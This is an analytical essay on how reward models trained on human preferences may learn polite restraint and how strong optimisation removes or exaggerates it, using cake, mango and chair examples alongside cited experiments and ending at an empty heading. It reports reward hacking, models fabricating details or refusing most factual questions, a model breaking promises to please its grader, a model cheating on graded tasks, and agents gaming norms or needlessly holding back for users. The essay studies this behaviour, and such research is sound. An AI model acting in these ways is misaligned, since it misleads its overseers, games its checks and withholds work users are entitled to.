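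For example, suppose a cake deserves one star. If the speaker says "terrible", the baker thinks there is an 80% chance it deserves one star and a 20% chance it deserves two. If the speaker says "not amazing", the baker thinks one, two, three and four stars are equally likely. "Terrible" scores higher on information by $\ln(0.8/0.25) \approx 1.16$, and "not amazing" scores higher on feelings by $2.5 - 1.2 = 1.3$. Leaving appearances aside, the speaker will favour "not amazing" if $\omega_{\text{soc}}$ is more than about nine-tenths of $\omega_{\text{inf}}$. In the original study, people who wanted to be both kind and informative tended to use such indirect phrases for bad cakes.

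Researchers can estimate the weights from many answers of this kind because the question states what the speaker really thinks, whereas a record of choices at a party contains only what the guest did.

Murthy and colleagues followed these weights through preference training in two open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained each model on two feedback datasets, UltraFeedback and Anthropic's HH-RLHF, with two training methods, for eight runs in all. The weights shifted most in the first quarter of training. UltraFeedback, which emphasises following instructions and truthfulness, led to more weight on information. HH-RLHF, which emphasises helpfulness and harmlessness, led to more weight on the listener's feelings. But the starting model seemed to matter more than the feedback or the method, and differences between Qwen and Llama persisted to the end of training.

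Murthy and colleagues suggest that pretraining helps explain these lasting differences. But both starting models had already been instruction-tuned, and that tuning may account for some of the difference. The experiment also measured assistants' responses rather than reward-model scores. It shows that feedback can change the balance between candour and kindness, but not whether a reward model takes into account why a rater preferred the kinder response.

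Commercial models from three companies changed their answers in the expected direction when explicitly asked to be kind or informative, and did so more sharply than people. This fits the results with pizza essays, where models did best when told what to value.

### Whether raters' choices express preferences

A reward model could take every prompt fully into account and still learn the wrong preferences if the labels do not reflect what raters prefer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some labels reflect no preference. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, or formed an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brought to mind.

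Ghafouri and colleagues looked for people in PRISM who had rated the same or nearly the same exchange more than once. In 136 of 683 such pairs, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person scored a chatbot's polite reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Of 44 inconsistent cases in which both the prompt and the response were repeated exactly, the researchers judged that 25 reflected no real opinion and 14 an opinion formed on the spot. They selected only inconsistent cases, so these proportions do not apply to ratings in general.

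Such errors may not cancel out. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful requests are, the less consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this filtering would produce a better reward model.

They say little about menu dependence. They mention that irrelevant alternatives can influence choices, and they cite Sniderman and Bullock's 2004 chapter on menu dependence in politics for the principle that a genuine preference should stay the same under equivalent conditions. Their own checks repeat a question later, reword it, change the order of the answers or ask related questions, but they don't vary which other options are available or who else is present.

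The cake chooser would pass all four checks. Someone who takes the second largest slice in company will do so again next week, however the host words the offer and whichever way the plate is turned. Ghafouri and colleagues' scheme would classify this as a genuine preference suitable for training. They do recognise that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will look reliable while answering a different question from the one intended. Similarly, a polite rater may reliably report which choice is proper when the developer wants to know which one the rater likes.

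### Two sources of restraint in the labels

Raters in ordinary RLHF rarely decide whether to give up something they want. They mostly judge an assistant's responses, so their labels can reflect restraint either because they hold back themselves or because they approve when the assistant recommends holding back.

Suppose a user writes that six colleagues are sharing a cake and asks which slice to take. One response recommends the largest, and the other suggests leaving it for someone else. A rater who prefers the second response approves of restraint, and the label is correct because this is better advice for that user. A reward model goes wrong, through a form of causal confusion, only if it associates the higher rating with the small slice instead of the waiting colleagues, and then scores advice to take a small slice higher even when the user is alone.

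Suppose an assistant drafts two versions of a speech introducing the rater at a conference. The rater enjoys the more flattering version but holds back and marks the modest one as better, because choosing the other would seem vain. The label is then a poor guide to which speech the rater likes, though it may still correctly indicate which one to deliver.

In both examples, the dataset records only that the modest response won. A reward model can take the colleagues into account because they are mentioned in the prompt, but it usually has no record of the rater's worry about seeming vain to whoever sees the ratings. The argument that modern reward models can read the situation therefore applies much better to approval of restraint than to a rater's own restraint.

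How often raters hold back in this way is unclear. The pen experiments show that people do so when others are affected or watching, but a paid rater comparing two answers to a stranger's question may have little reason to. People who rate responses to their own requests probably have more reason. Researchers could measure the effect by having people rate the same conversations in private and in front of others, so that any change would come from the rater's situation. Keeping the rating private and changing the people mentioned in the conversation would measure approval instead. Asking raters for their reasons could also help distinguish restraint from approval.

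### The same slices with and without company

The most direct test of a finished reward model would score the same responses with and without another person present. Let $y_L$ be a response that recommends the large slice and $y_S$ one that recommends the small slice, with neither mentioning other people. The prompts $x_a$ and $x_c$ ask the same question, but the user is alone in $x_a$ and has company in $x_c$. The test needs two gaps:

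$$G_a = r(x_a, y_L) - r(x_a, y_S), \qquad G_c = r(x_c, y_L) - r(x_c, y_S).$$

Any amount that a prompt adds to both responses' scores cancels out. For slices one unit apart, the cake model gives $G_a = w$ and $G_c = w + v$, so $G_c - G_a = v$, the effect of company.

A model whose scores matched the cake chooser's preferences would have a positive $G_a$ and a negative $G_c$. If the two gaps were equal, the model would not be taking company into account. If both were negative and $G_c$ was lower, the model would be taking company into account but still marking down large slices for someone alone. A researcher who reported only the difference between the gaps would miss this misreading.

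The test would need several controls. Adding any sentence to a prompt may change the scores, so some prompts should add an irrelevant one, such as "The radio is on." In others, the colleagues should have eaten already, to separate the effect of their presence from the effect of their claim to the cake. A plate with two equally large slices would show whether the scores reflect that taking one still leaves a large slice for somebody else. Researchers would also need people's answers to the same questions, since a low score for large slices could reflect sensible advice about sugar.

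No published study appears to have run this test on a reward model. The closest is *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026), which tested eight assistants on 1,227 pairs of situations. In each pair, the user's request and a remembered preference stay the same, but the preference should guide the answer in only one situation. In one pair, a user who likes painfully spicy food asks what to order at a noodle restaurant. In one version nobody else is sharing the bowl, and in the other, someone sharing it has been hiccuping after trying the table sauce.

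Choosing from four fixed replies is similar to a reward model's task. When the assistants did this, the best, Claude Opus 5, got both situations right in 66% of pairs, and the worst, Grok 4.6, in 24%. Without the description of the situation, the models were almost equally likely to follow the preference in both cases, so they had been using the description. But when they wrote their own answers, they followed the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of the pairs that Lu and colleagues could score, and both answers suited their situations in only 4% to 18%.

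These assistants showed too little restraint, whereas mistaking restraint for dislike would lead to too much when the user is alone. But only 205 of the pairs vary the user's companions, and the rest vary things such as the user's time, money or health. The assistants also received the preference as a written statement, so they never had to infer that the user likes spicy food from meals where the user politely ordered something mild.

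## What strong optimisation does to learned restraint

A reward model's scores matter only when something optimises for them. Light optimisation changes an assistant's behaviour little, so small faults in the scores hardly show. Strong optimisation finds whatever scores highest, even if it is unlike anything people compared to produce the training data. Strong optimisation can eliminate restraint or exaggerate it beyond how any person would behave, depending on how the reward model has encoded it.

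### Rising scores and falling quality

The strength of optimisation is easiest to measure in best-of-n sampling, which delivers the top-scoring of $n$ drafts. Imagine ranking every draft the assistant might write by its score, from $u = 0$ for the worst to $u = 1$ for the best. Delivering the best of $n$ makes a draft at rank $u$ more common by a factor of $nu^{n-1}$. The average logarithm of this factor over the delivered responses is the divergence from the assistant's starting behaviour, the same quantity that carries the price $\tau$ in reinforcement learning:

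$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

This gives 0 for a single draft, 0.64 for $n = 4$, 3.17 for $n = 64$ and 8.01 for $n = 8{,}192$. (If drafts can tie, the formula is an upper limit.)

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the classic measurements of what happens to true quality along the way. Human labels were too expensive, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models on most of those labels. They then optimised against the proxies and scored the results with both. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If $d$ is the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed

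$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on such things as the size of the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back at zero at twice that distance, so four times the divergence that gives the best result wipes out the whole gain. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it went on to predict the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

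Plain noise doesn't produce a curve like this. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for the proxy still raises the true reward, but by less than the proxy score rises. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an even milder case, a proxy that is too high by the same amount everywhere. It ranks responses correctly, so best-of-n does no harm. Quality usually falls only when the proxy's errors favour the same responses that optimisation favours. A negative weight on size creates such errors for someone eating alone, and quality falls from the start.

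In newer measurements, the gold score sometimes falls and sometimes only stops rising. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained assistants against a language model that graded answers by written criteria. On medical questions, a stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak. Randomly leaving out about half the criteria at each step reduced that fall to 16.4 points.

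*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) found a plateau instead. Between 41% and 66% of the rise in proxy score was not matched by a rise in the gold score, but the gold score barely dropped.

The experiment also shows how a reward model's biases shape the assistant trained against it. Two of the proxies learned from the same pool of comparisons and were about equally accurate, but the one built on Qwen gave higher scores to confident detail, while the one built on Llama gave higher scores to displays of diligence. Assistants trained against the Qwen proxy invented details about nonexistent studies, towns and companies in 97% to 100% of probes. Those trained against the Llama proxy mostly stopped answering factual questions and instead explained how to look up the answer. The share of questions they left unanswered rose from 10% to 67% in one assistant and from 21%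 to 98% in the other. Sycophancy, which neither proxy scored higher than honest answers, hardly changed.

The deflected questions are the closest example in these studies of exaggerated restraint, although declining to answer a question is different from leaving a slice of cake for someone else. Some caution about facts is reasonable, but optimisation strengthened a leaning toward caution until the assistant answered almost nothing.

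More data would normally help. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove an upper limit on the gain in true reward from $M$ comparisons and a divergence budget $K$:

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of true reward among responses and $p$ is the fraction of responses relevant to a given prompt. The formula suggests that the budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, since a smaller budget wastes information and a larger one risks overoptimisation. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 drafts per prompt, the best achievable gain grew with the square root of $\log M$, as predicted.

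But their labels, like those of Gao and colleagues and Wang and colleagues, came from the gold model itself, so they could contain noise but not choices made out of politeness. More polite choices only make the reward model more confident that people dislike an option they want, yet a developer who followed the formula would respond to the extra data by allowing stronger optimisation.

### A flat penalty or a dislike of size

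Suppose a reward model encodes restraint as a flat penalty of 1 point for taking the last item. An assistant is advising someone on whether to take the last mango, and at first it recommends the mango in half of its answers. If the mango's learned quality is 0.8 points higher than the apple's, taking the mango scores 0.2 lower overall than taking the apple. If its quality is 1.2 points higher, taking it scores 0.2 higher.

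Suppose instead that the model has learned a weight of −0.1 per unit of size, much weaker than the negative weight that two-slice plates at parties can produce. The plate holds slices of sizes 1 to 5, and the assistant at first recommends each equally often.

Liu and colleagues describe a training objective whose optimal assistant gives each response with a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$. Lowering the penalty weight $\tau$ makes the optimisation stronger.

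| Price $\tau$ | Leaves the mango (quality gain 0.8) | Leaves the mango (quality gain 1.2) | Picks the smallest slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| 1 | 55% | 45% | 24% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 12% | 64% |
| 0.02 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | 99% |

The flat penalty stays at 1 point however hard the system optimises. Restraint therefore becomes almost absolute when the quality gain is below 1 and disappears when it is above 1. People also abandon their manners when the temptation is great enough, as Engel and Van Lange found with money, but they do so gradually. With strong optimisation, a difference of 0.4 points in quality is enough to switch the system from one extreme to the other.

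The weight on size has no such threshold. Even at a weight of −0.1, the assistant ends up recommending the smallest slice nearly every time, although the cake chooser takes the size 4 slice from this plate in company and the size 5 slice when alone.

Best-of-n can override the flat penalty even when large quality gains are rare. Suppose all restrained drafts are equally good, and each draft has a 5% chance of taking the last item and beating the restrained drafts by more than 1 point in quality. The chance that such a draft wins is 19% with 4 drafts and 96% with 64.

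This depends on the restrained drafts all being alike. If restrained and greedy drafts have the same average quality and vary equally (for example, normally with a standard deviation of 1), a larger search also finds better restrained drafts. A draft with a total score of 3 is then about 33 times as likely to be restrained as greedy, and the penalty becomes more effective as $n$ grows. Strong optimisation threatens restraint when the greedy drafts are better on average by more than the penalty, or when they vary more, so that a wide search finds exceptional ones.

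A single rule covers these cases. Let $t$ be 1 for a restrained response and 0 otherwise, and let $\lambda = 1/\tau$ be the strength of optimisation. The share of restrained responses changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[t]}{d\lambda} = \mathrm{Cov}(t, r).$$

Restraint becomes more common during training when restrained responses score higher than average, and rarer when they score lower. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests a similar relation, the Price equation, in small language models. The researchers gave responses an artificial trait and varied how strongly it correlated with quality. Traits correlated with reward became more common, negatively correlated ones became rarer, and the equation closely matched the changes. A trait that no response displayed could not change. An assistant that never produces a restrained response therefore can't learn restraint from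 a reward model, however highly the model would score it.

The figures for mangoes and cake are deduced from these formulas. The experiments support the general mechanism, but none started with a reward model trained on polite choices.

Some reward models may be more likely than others to rely on size. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train the assistant on comparisons without a separate reward model, and finds a similar rise and fall. Models with less capacity relied more on simple features such as length, and the size of a slice is also a simple feature.

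### Getting round a rule about the largest slice

A better reward model might represent the norm itself. For example, it could give half a point for each unit of size and subtract 1 point for taking the single largest slice. The slices in {1, 2, 3} would then score 0.5, 1 and 0.5, so the model would pick size 2. It would pick a 3 from {2, 3, 3}, because neither 3 is the single largest. This exactly reproduces the cake chooser's behaviour in company when slices are one unit apart.

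An assistant that can also influence the menu could satisfy this rule without being considerate, for example by taking a slice a crumb smaller than the largest. Suppose it has to divide 12 units of cake among its user and six colleagues. Seven equal slices give the user about 1.7 units and a score of about 0.86. If the assistant instead cuts one slice of 5, one of 4.99 and five of 0.4, then serves the user the 4.99 slice, the score is about 2.5. This satisfies the rule because the user hasn't taken the largest slice, but it leaves five colleagues with almost nothing.

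The assistant can also raise its score by adding a larger slice. On the plate {1, 2, 3}, taking size 3 scores 0.5. Once the assistant adds a slice of size 4, taking size 3 scores 1.5. This is harmless if the new slice is good cake that somebody else can have, and the cake chooser would do the same. But if the new slice is stale or already promised to someone, size 3 is still the best slice anyone else could have taken.

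Both tricks work because the score includes the user's cake but not everyone else's. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives general conditions under which optimising any fixed but incomplete account of what people want leads to arbitrarily large losses. These conditions involve shared resources that support several things people care about, including some missing from the account. The cake is such a resource, but there are only 12 units of it, so the loss at this party is limited.

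These tricks are also deductions, and only the first has anything close to experimental support. Wang and colleagues trained an assistant with audits of any response on which two proxies disagreed by more than a set threshold. The audit replaced the proxy score with the gold score and penalised the assistant if the proxy score was far above it. Just below the threshold there were 3.7% more responses than a smooth curve predicted, compared with 0.1% when audits were random. The 3.7% excess could still be chance, since its 95% interval runs from −0.2% to 7.6%. The share of responses audited also rose during training, so the assistant wasn't avoiding audits on any large scale.

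### When leaving the slice becomes the goal

People often hold back as a means to something else, such as other people's enjoyment or their own reputation. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that optimising a reward can lead to very bad results if the reward counts a means as valuable in itself. In its example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream for her health. An assistant that concludes she enjoys vegetables will cook more of them, when it should look for healthier ice cream.

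Their formal example has three states. An agent waits in a common state until it gets the chance to move to an intermediate state, where it loses 1 point per step. From there it can go on to the goal, which earns a reward and returns it to the common state. Suppose the wait takes 100 steps on average and the goal is worth 100 points. A full round then lasts about 102 steps and earns 99 points, or 0.97 per step. If the learned reward gives the intermediate state +5 instead of −1, because people value being on the way to the goal, a full round scores about 1.03 per step, while staying in the intermediate state scores 5. An agent that optimises this reward stays there forever, at a true reward of −1 per step, which is the worst possible result.

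Marklund and colleagues prove that in this example any fixed degree of confusion between means and end, however slight, has the same effect once the goal is valuable enough and the wait long enough. They also show that the confusion can arise when people compare single steps and favour those that lead somewhere good, because a standard reward model then learns the long-run value of each state and treats it as immediate reward.

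The theorem covers only this three-state example, but something similar happened in a real experiment. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player climbs a ladder to reach a key. Van Roy (2025) recounts in *Reward Learning* that an agent trained on a reward learned from human comparisons got stuck at the top of the ladder.

By analogy, a reward model that scores leaving a slice as good in itself would favour an assistant that keeps leaving slices whether or not anyone eats them. If asked to organise a lunch, the assistant might keep inviting everyone else to choose first and never place the order. The analogy fits some of Sen's explanations for the garden party guest better than others. Holding back to protect a reputation is clearly a means to something else, but a guest who thinks it wrong to beat others to the chair may hold back partly as an end in itself. A reward model that treated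 that guest's restraint as good in itself would be less mistaken.

### Restraint that disappears to please the grader

Optimisation can also remove restraint when the reward model is sound, because developers train assistants on other rewards too. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes sandboxes in which an automated scorer checks only whether the agent completed its task. The scorer therefore always rewards completion, including when a person would have wanted the agent to hold back. An agent that books the last meeting room earns full marks even if another team needed the room more.

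An assistant may also learn to work out what its grader rewards and do that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in one reinforcement-learning run without safety training. They trained some copies of each version on made-up documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and other copies on documents in which the two are reversed. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

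A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when its documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they said the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader rose during training.

Keeping a promise at the cost of the task resembles restraint, since both mean giving up a gain because a norm counts against taking it. If the assistant is considerate in order to please graders, that behaviour may disappear even if no gain in quality outweighs a learned penalty. It may also look secure for as long as the assistant believes that graders reward it, as the 9% suggests.

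The two explanations predict different behaviour. If a quality gain has overridden a penalty, the assistant should show restraint again when the last mango is only slightly better than the apple, whatever it believes about its grader. If the assistant is pleasing a grader, its restraint should change with its beliefs about the grader, even when the fruit stays the same. Højmark and colleagues' method could test this, but they studied promises and coding style rather than choices about the last item on a plate.

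Højmark and colleagues point out that pleasing the grader is a general strategy that scores well in many environments, so the toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that more diverse training makes it more likely to emerge. In December 2026, van der Weij and colleagues introduced Trait Selection Decomposition in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. This framework measures how much each training pressure contributes to making a trait more common. It could in principle show whether an assistant lost its restraint because training favoured better answers or because it favoured pleasing the grader.

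Other evidence suggests that not every model learns to please graders, and that a model that does may not do so in every situation. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, tried to replicate the o3 result on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports an experiment by Qi and colleagues at Anthropic, who trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find. It cheated on graded tasks but was no worse than the ordinary model on alignment tests that didn't involve grading. It misbehaved on those too when the prompt said that the task would be graded and a grader was clearly visible. An assistant like this might be considerate in ordinary conversation but grasping whenever a request looks like a test.

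### Would limits on optimisation preserve restraint?

The usual protection is to stop the assistant drifting too far from its starting behaviour. Wang and colleagues credit their plateau to a penalty on this drift. In exploratory runs, the gold score fell from its peak by 0.067 standard deviations when the penalty was 0.001, and by at most 0.007 when it was 0.01 or 0.05. If the starting assistant already shows restraint and deference, staying close to it should preserve them.

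Divergence is a crude measure of what an assistant has lost. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, penalising divergence had much the same effect as stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. They also warn that a small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour substantially with little divergence. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a case from legal reasoning in which a model's accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of training, while its measured divergence stayed below 0.01.

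Optimisation can remove learned restraint with little divergence from the original model. Suppose an assistant initially leaves the last item 90% of the time. Making it always take the item requires a KL divergence of $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ on those prompts, which is less than best-of-64 sampling produces. If only one prompt in a hundred involves a last item, the average divergence over all prompts is 0.023. A developer who watched the average would hardly notice that the assistant had stopped leaving the last item.

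Correcting for a suspicious feature uniformly can also backfire. Wang and colleagues penalised length because their assistants had been padding answers. The penalty kept answers short, but judges preferred them to the starting assistant's answers only 60% of the time, compared with 67% without the penalty.

A developer could instead treat the norm as a constraint, so that the assistant looks for the best response among those that don't take the last item while others are waiting. No gain in quality could then justify breaking the norm. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives some theoretical support for judging actions directly. It proves that, under fairly natural conditions, almost any objective based only on outcomes leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe. However, the remedy it analyses is to limit the agent's capabilities by the right amount, which is closer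 to capping optimisation than to imposing a rule about polite behaviour.

A constraint also has to describe the norm correctly. A rule against taking the largest slice still permits taking the 4.99 slice or the slice next to a stale decoy. If the reward model has already put a negative weight on size, adding the constraint doesn't remove it, so the assistant still serves a crumb to someone eating alone. A constraint without exceptions is also stricter than most people's manners.

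## Whether assistants hold back when nobody else is affected

A user asks an AI agent to book a seat for a long train journey. The carriage is nearly empty, every seat costs the same, and only one seat has a table. The user would love the table, but the agent books an ordinary seat. Nobody else wanted the table, so the user is less comfortable and no other passenger benefits. A reward model fitted to the choices of polite travellers on crowded trains could cause this, because it might score the only table seat low even when the train is empty.

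An online shop can misleadingly resemble a party in the same way. It lists each television once, however many are in stock, so the largest one on the page looks like the last large slice on a plate. An agent that followed a rule against taking the single largest option would buy the second largest, even though the shop has plenty of the largest. As the mixed-company calculation showed, a reward fitted without information about who else is affected can go badly wrong when the chooser is alone.

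When assistants only gave advice, users could ignore a bad suggestion. Personal agents now act on their own choices, so a user who gets a decent television may never learn that the agent passed over a better one. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI opened its Dots agents, previously limited to a $100 plan, to subscribers paying $20 a month, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases through the accounts a user connects. Meta's rival agent, Muse, books appointments and fills grocery carts, and has had millions of downloads, according to CNA's *Meta starts selling $299 Muse Charm AI device*.

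These agents should be able to find out whether anyone else is involved. Parvez (2026) notes in *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* that both can read a user's emails and calendar, which may well indicate that the user is travelling alone. But the experiments with reversed preferences showed that a model can have the relevant fact and still not learn to use it.

### Choosing on someone's behalf

It is harder to say what the agent should do when other people are present. Sen's garden party guest would not grab the comfortable chair but would be delighted to be given it. An agent that copied the guest's behaviour would leave the chair, but the guest might have preferred that the agent take it.

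Suppose the comfortable chair is worth 5 to the guest and an ordinary one 3. Let $e$ be the embarrassment of taking the good chair in person, and $h$ how much it bothers the guest that somebody else goes without it. If an agent takes the chair, perhaps only a share $\delta$ of the embarrassment remains, and the chair is worth

$$V = 5 - \delta e - h.$$

Suppose one guest is only embarrassed to take the comfortable chair ($e = 3$, $h = 0$), and another cares only about the person who would lose it ($e = 0$, $h = 3$). Both value the chair at 2, and when they choose for themselves ($\delta = 1$), both take the ordinary one, so their choices look identical. The embarrassed guest wants an agent to take the comfortable chair if $\delta$ is below two-thirds, but the other guest never wants this if someone else would lose the chair. When nobody else is around, $e$ and $h$ are both 0, so both guests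 want the comfortable chair and the agent is wrong to leave it.

But an agent is not much like the host, who is entitled to decide who sits where. An agent that claims the chair for its user is more like a servant sent running across the lawn. If everyone knows whose agent it is, the user may be just as embarrassed as if they had run themselves. One participant in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a market in which AI agents traded employees' belongings, had a good reason to want the agent to show restraint. The participant asked for friendly bargaining because the other traders were coworkers and it was important to seem nice.

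Another argument for consideration doesn't depend on what the user wants. Someone still goes without the last mango, whether a guest or a guest's agent took it. Agents could make the problem worse, since an agent can watch all night for a free table at a popular restaurant while people who book for themselves are asleep.

People seem to hold agents to norms of fairness. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked 1,153 people in Britain to rate 11 ways of splitting £10 in a dictator game. Half rated splits made by a person, and half rated splits made by a language model to which a person had delegated the decision. Participants could earn a bonus for giving the most common answer, so the ratings measure what they thought others would consider appropriate. Delegation did not change the most common answers, but people rated the model's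 offers as less appropriate overall. In a second experiment, the recipient could refuse an offer, leaving both sides with nothing. People thought it more appropriate to refuse a machine's offer than a person's.

An agent that takes what its user would politely leave may therefore get the user into trouble as well as harm others. But Niszczota and Antoniou asked about the norm, not about what people want from their own agent. Their result also doesn't justify holding back on an empty train, where there is nobody to be fair to.

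### How language models share money

Researchers have mostly used economic games designed for people to test how considerate language models are. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The researchers ran each game 100 times per model.

Besides the dictator game, the experiments included the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players earns more by defecting, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. In the public goods game, four players can each put their money into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. Each player gets back only half of their own contribution, so an individual always earns more by keeping the money, but everyone's money doubles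 if all four contribute.

| Ordinary model → reasoning model | Share given away (dictator) | Cooperates (prisoner's dilemma) | Contributes (public goods) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 50% → 42% | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47% → 30% | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 49% → 28% | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 41% → 32% | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

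The ordinary models' generosity looks much more like a norm of equal shares than a dislike of money. GPT-4o split the money equally in 99% of its dictator games, whereas a reward with a negative weight on the amount kept would favour giving everything away. GPT-4o was also more generous than most human dictators, who keep the larger part, so it may have learned what people write about fairness rather than what they do with money.

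Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o itself reason. It contributed in 96% of public goods games when it answered at once and in 33% when it first worked through 15 steps. Asking it to reconsider its first decision cut its contributions by 58%. The underlying model was the same, so its training can't explain the difference, and reasoning easily overcame any reluctance to take money that training had given it. However, the reasoning was not neutral. GPT-4o wrote its own list of steps, and in one example the last step was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest. It may simply have been repeating the answer that economics textbooks give to this exercise.

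Reasoning doesn't always have such a large effect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet still cooperated in more than nine out of ten games after extended thinking, and DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated to begin with. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) also found that reasoning models became free-riders in public goods games.

A more recent comparison found the opposite. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) had models play public goods games over several rounds. People usually contribute less as such a game goes on. A simple program that matches other players' contributions reproduces this decline, with its contributions falling from 48% of its money to 7%. Of the 11 language models, seven contributed more at the end than at the start, three contributed the same amount and only one contributed less. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model either cooperated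 far more often than people do or never cooperated.

Newer models are therefore not uniformly greedier, and results differ between games on how considerate an agent will be. Results are also mixed in trust games, where one player sends money to another, the amount grows on the way, and the second player decides how much to send back. People typically send about half, but trust "collapsed" in newer GPT models, according to *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* (2025). *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) found that language models resembled people in a single round and diverged from them more when play continued.

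None of these games closely resembles shopping for a user. In a typical prompt, from *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026), the model must divide $100 between itself and another player. The model can't spend the money, and no user loses out if it gives the money away. *Benevolent Dictators* (2025) adds that earlier experiments often assigned models personas and scenarios that don't resemble everyday use.

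### A person, a computer or nobody

To detect misplaced restraint, researchers would need to keep the amounts the same and change who receives the money. If a model gives $50 to a person, nothing to a computer that can't use money, and nothing when there is no recipient, its giving depends on whether anyone benefits. If it still turns down the larger sum when nobody gets the rest, it may be treating the sum itself as undesirable.

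Several experiments change the partner, but none removes the partner. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) told models either that they were playing a public goods game with another AI or that they were playing with themselves. The change shifted contributions by four points at most. For most models, being told they were playing with themselves reduced cooperation under a prompt that favoured the group and increased it under a selfish one. The effect of a learned penalty on keeping money would not reverse with the prompt in this way.

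*When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) compares human and machine recipients. Its 64 simulated students divided benefits between members of two groups. In one condition both groups were AI agents, and in the second the agents were told that everyone in the other group was human. Any gain for one recipient was a loss for the other, so the task measured favouritism but could not show whether an agent would give up a benefit to itself or a user.

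Language models, like people, seem to behave differently when watched. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025), a review, reports that models gave more in dictator games when told that a third party would see their choices. This is some evidence that their generosity depends on the situation, though a person who sees a choice is different from one who would lose out because of it.

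Imitation of human text could explain this result without any reward model. The same review describes a finding by Mei and colleagues that a language model's answer was, on average, more probable among human answers than a randomly chosen person's answer. This can happen when a model keeps giving the most common reply. Suppose 40% of people choose A, 30% B and 30% C. A randomly chosen person's answer has an average probability of $0.4^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.34$, while a model that always answers A scores 0.40. A model could learn such stereotyped generosity from stories and research papers before any training on preferences.

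Some apparent restraint may also be poor strategy. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), models played an employee who chose whether to work or shirk while a computer-controlled employer chose whether to inspect. GPT-4.1 earned an average of 18.5 per round. When the prompt asked it to predict the employer's move first, it earned 27.8, about as much as people did. The new prompt didn't tell it to be less considerate, so its low earnings had come from failing to anticipate the employer. GPT-5 did about as well as people without this help, and it outperformed them in a version of rock-paper-scissors. This shows that GPT-5 has no general reluctance to win against a computer, but neither game included an attractive item that it could choose to leave.

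### Agents running a shop

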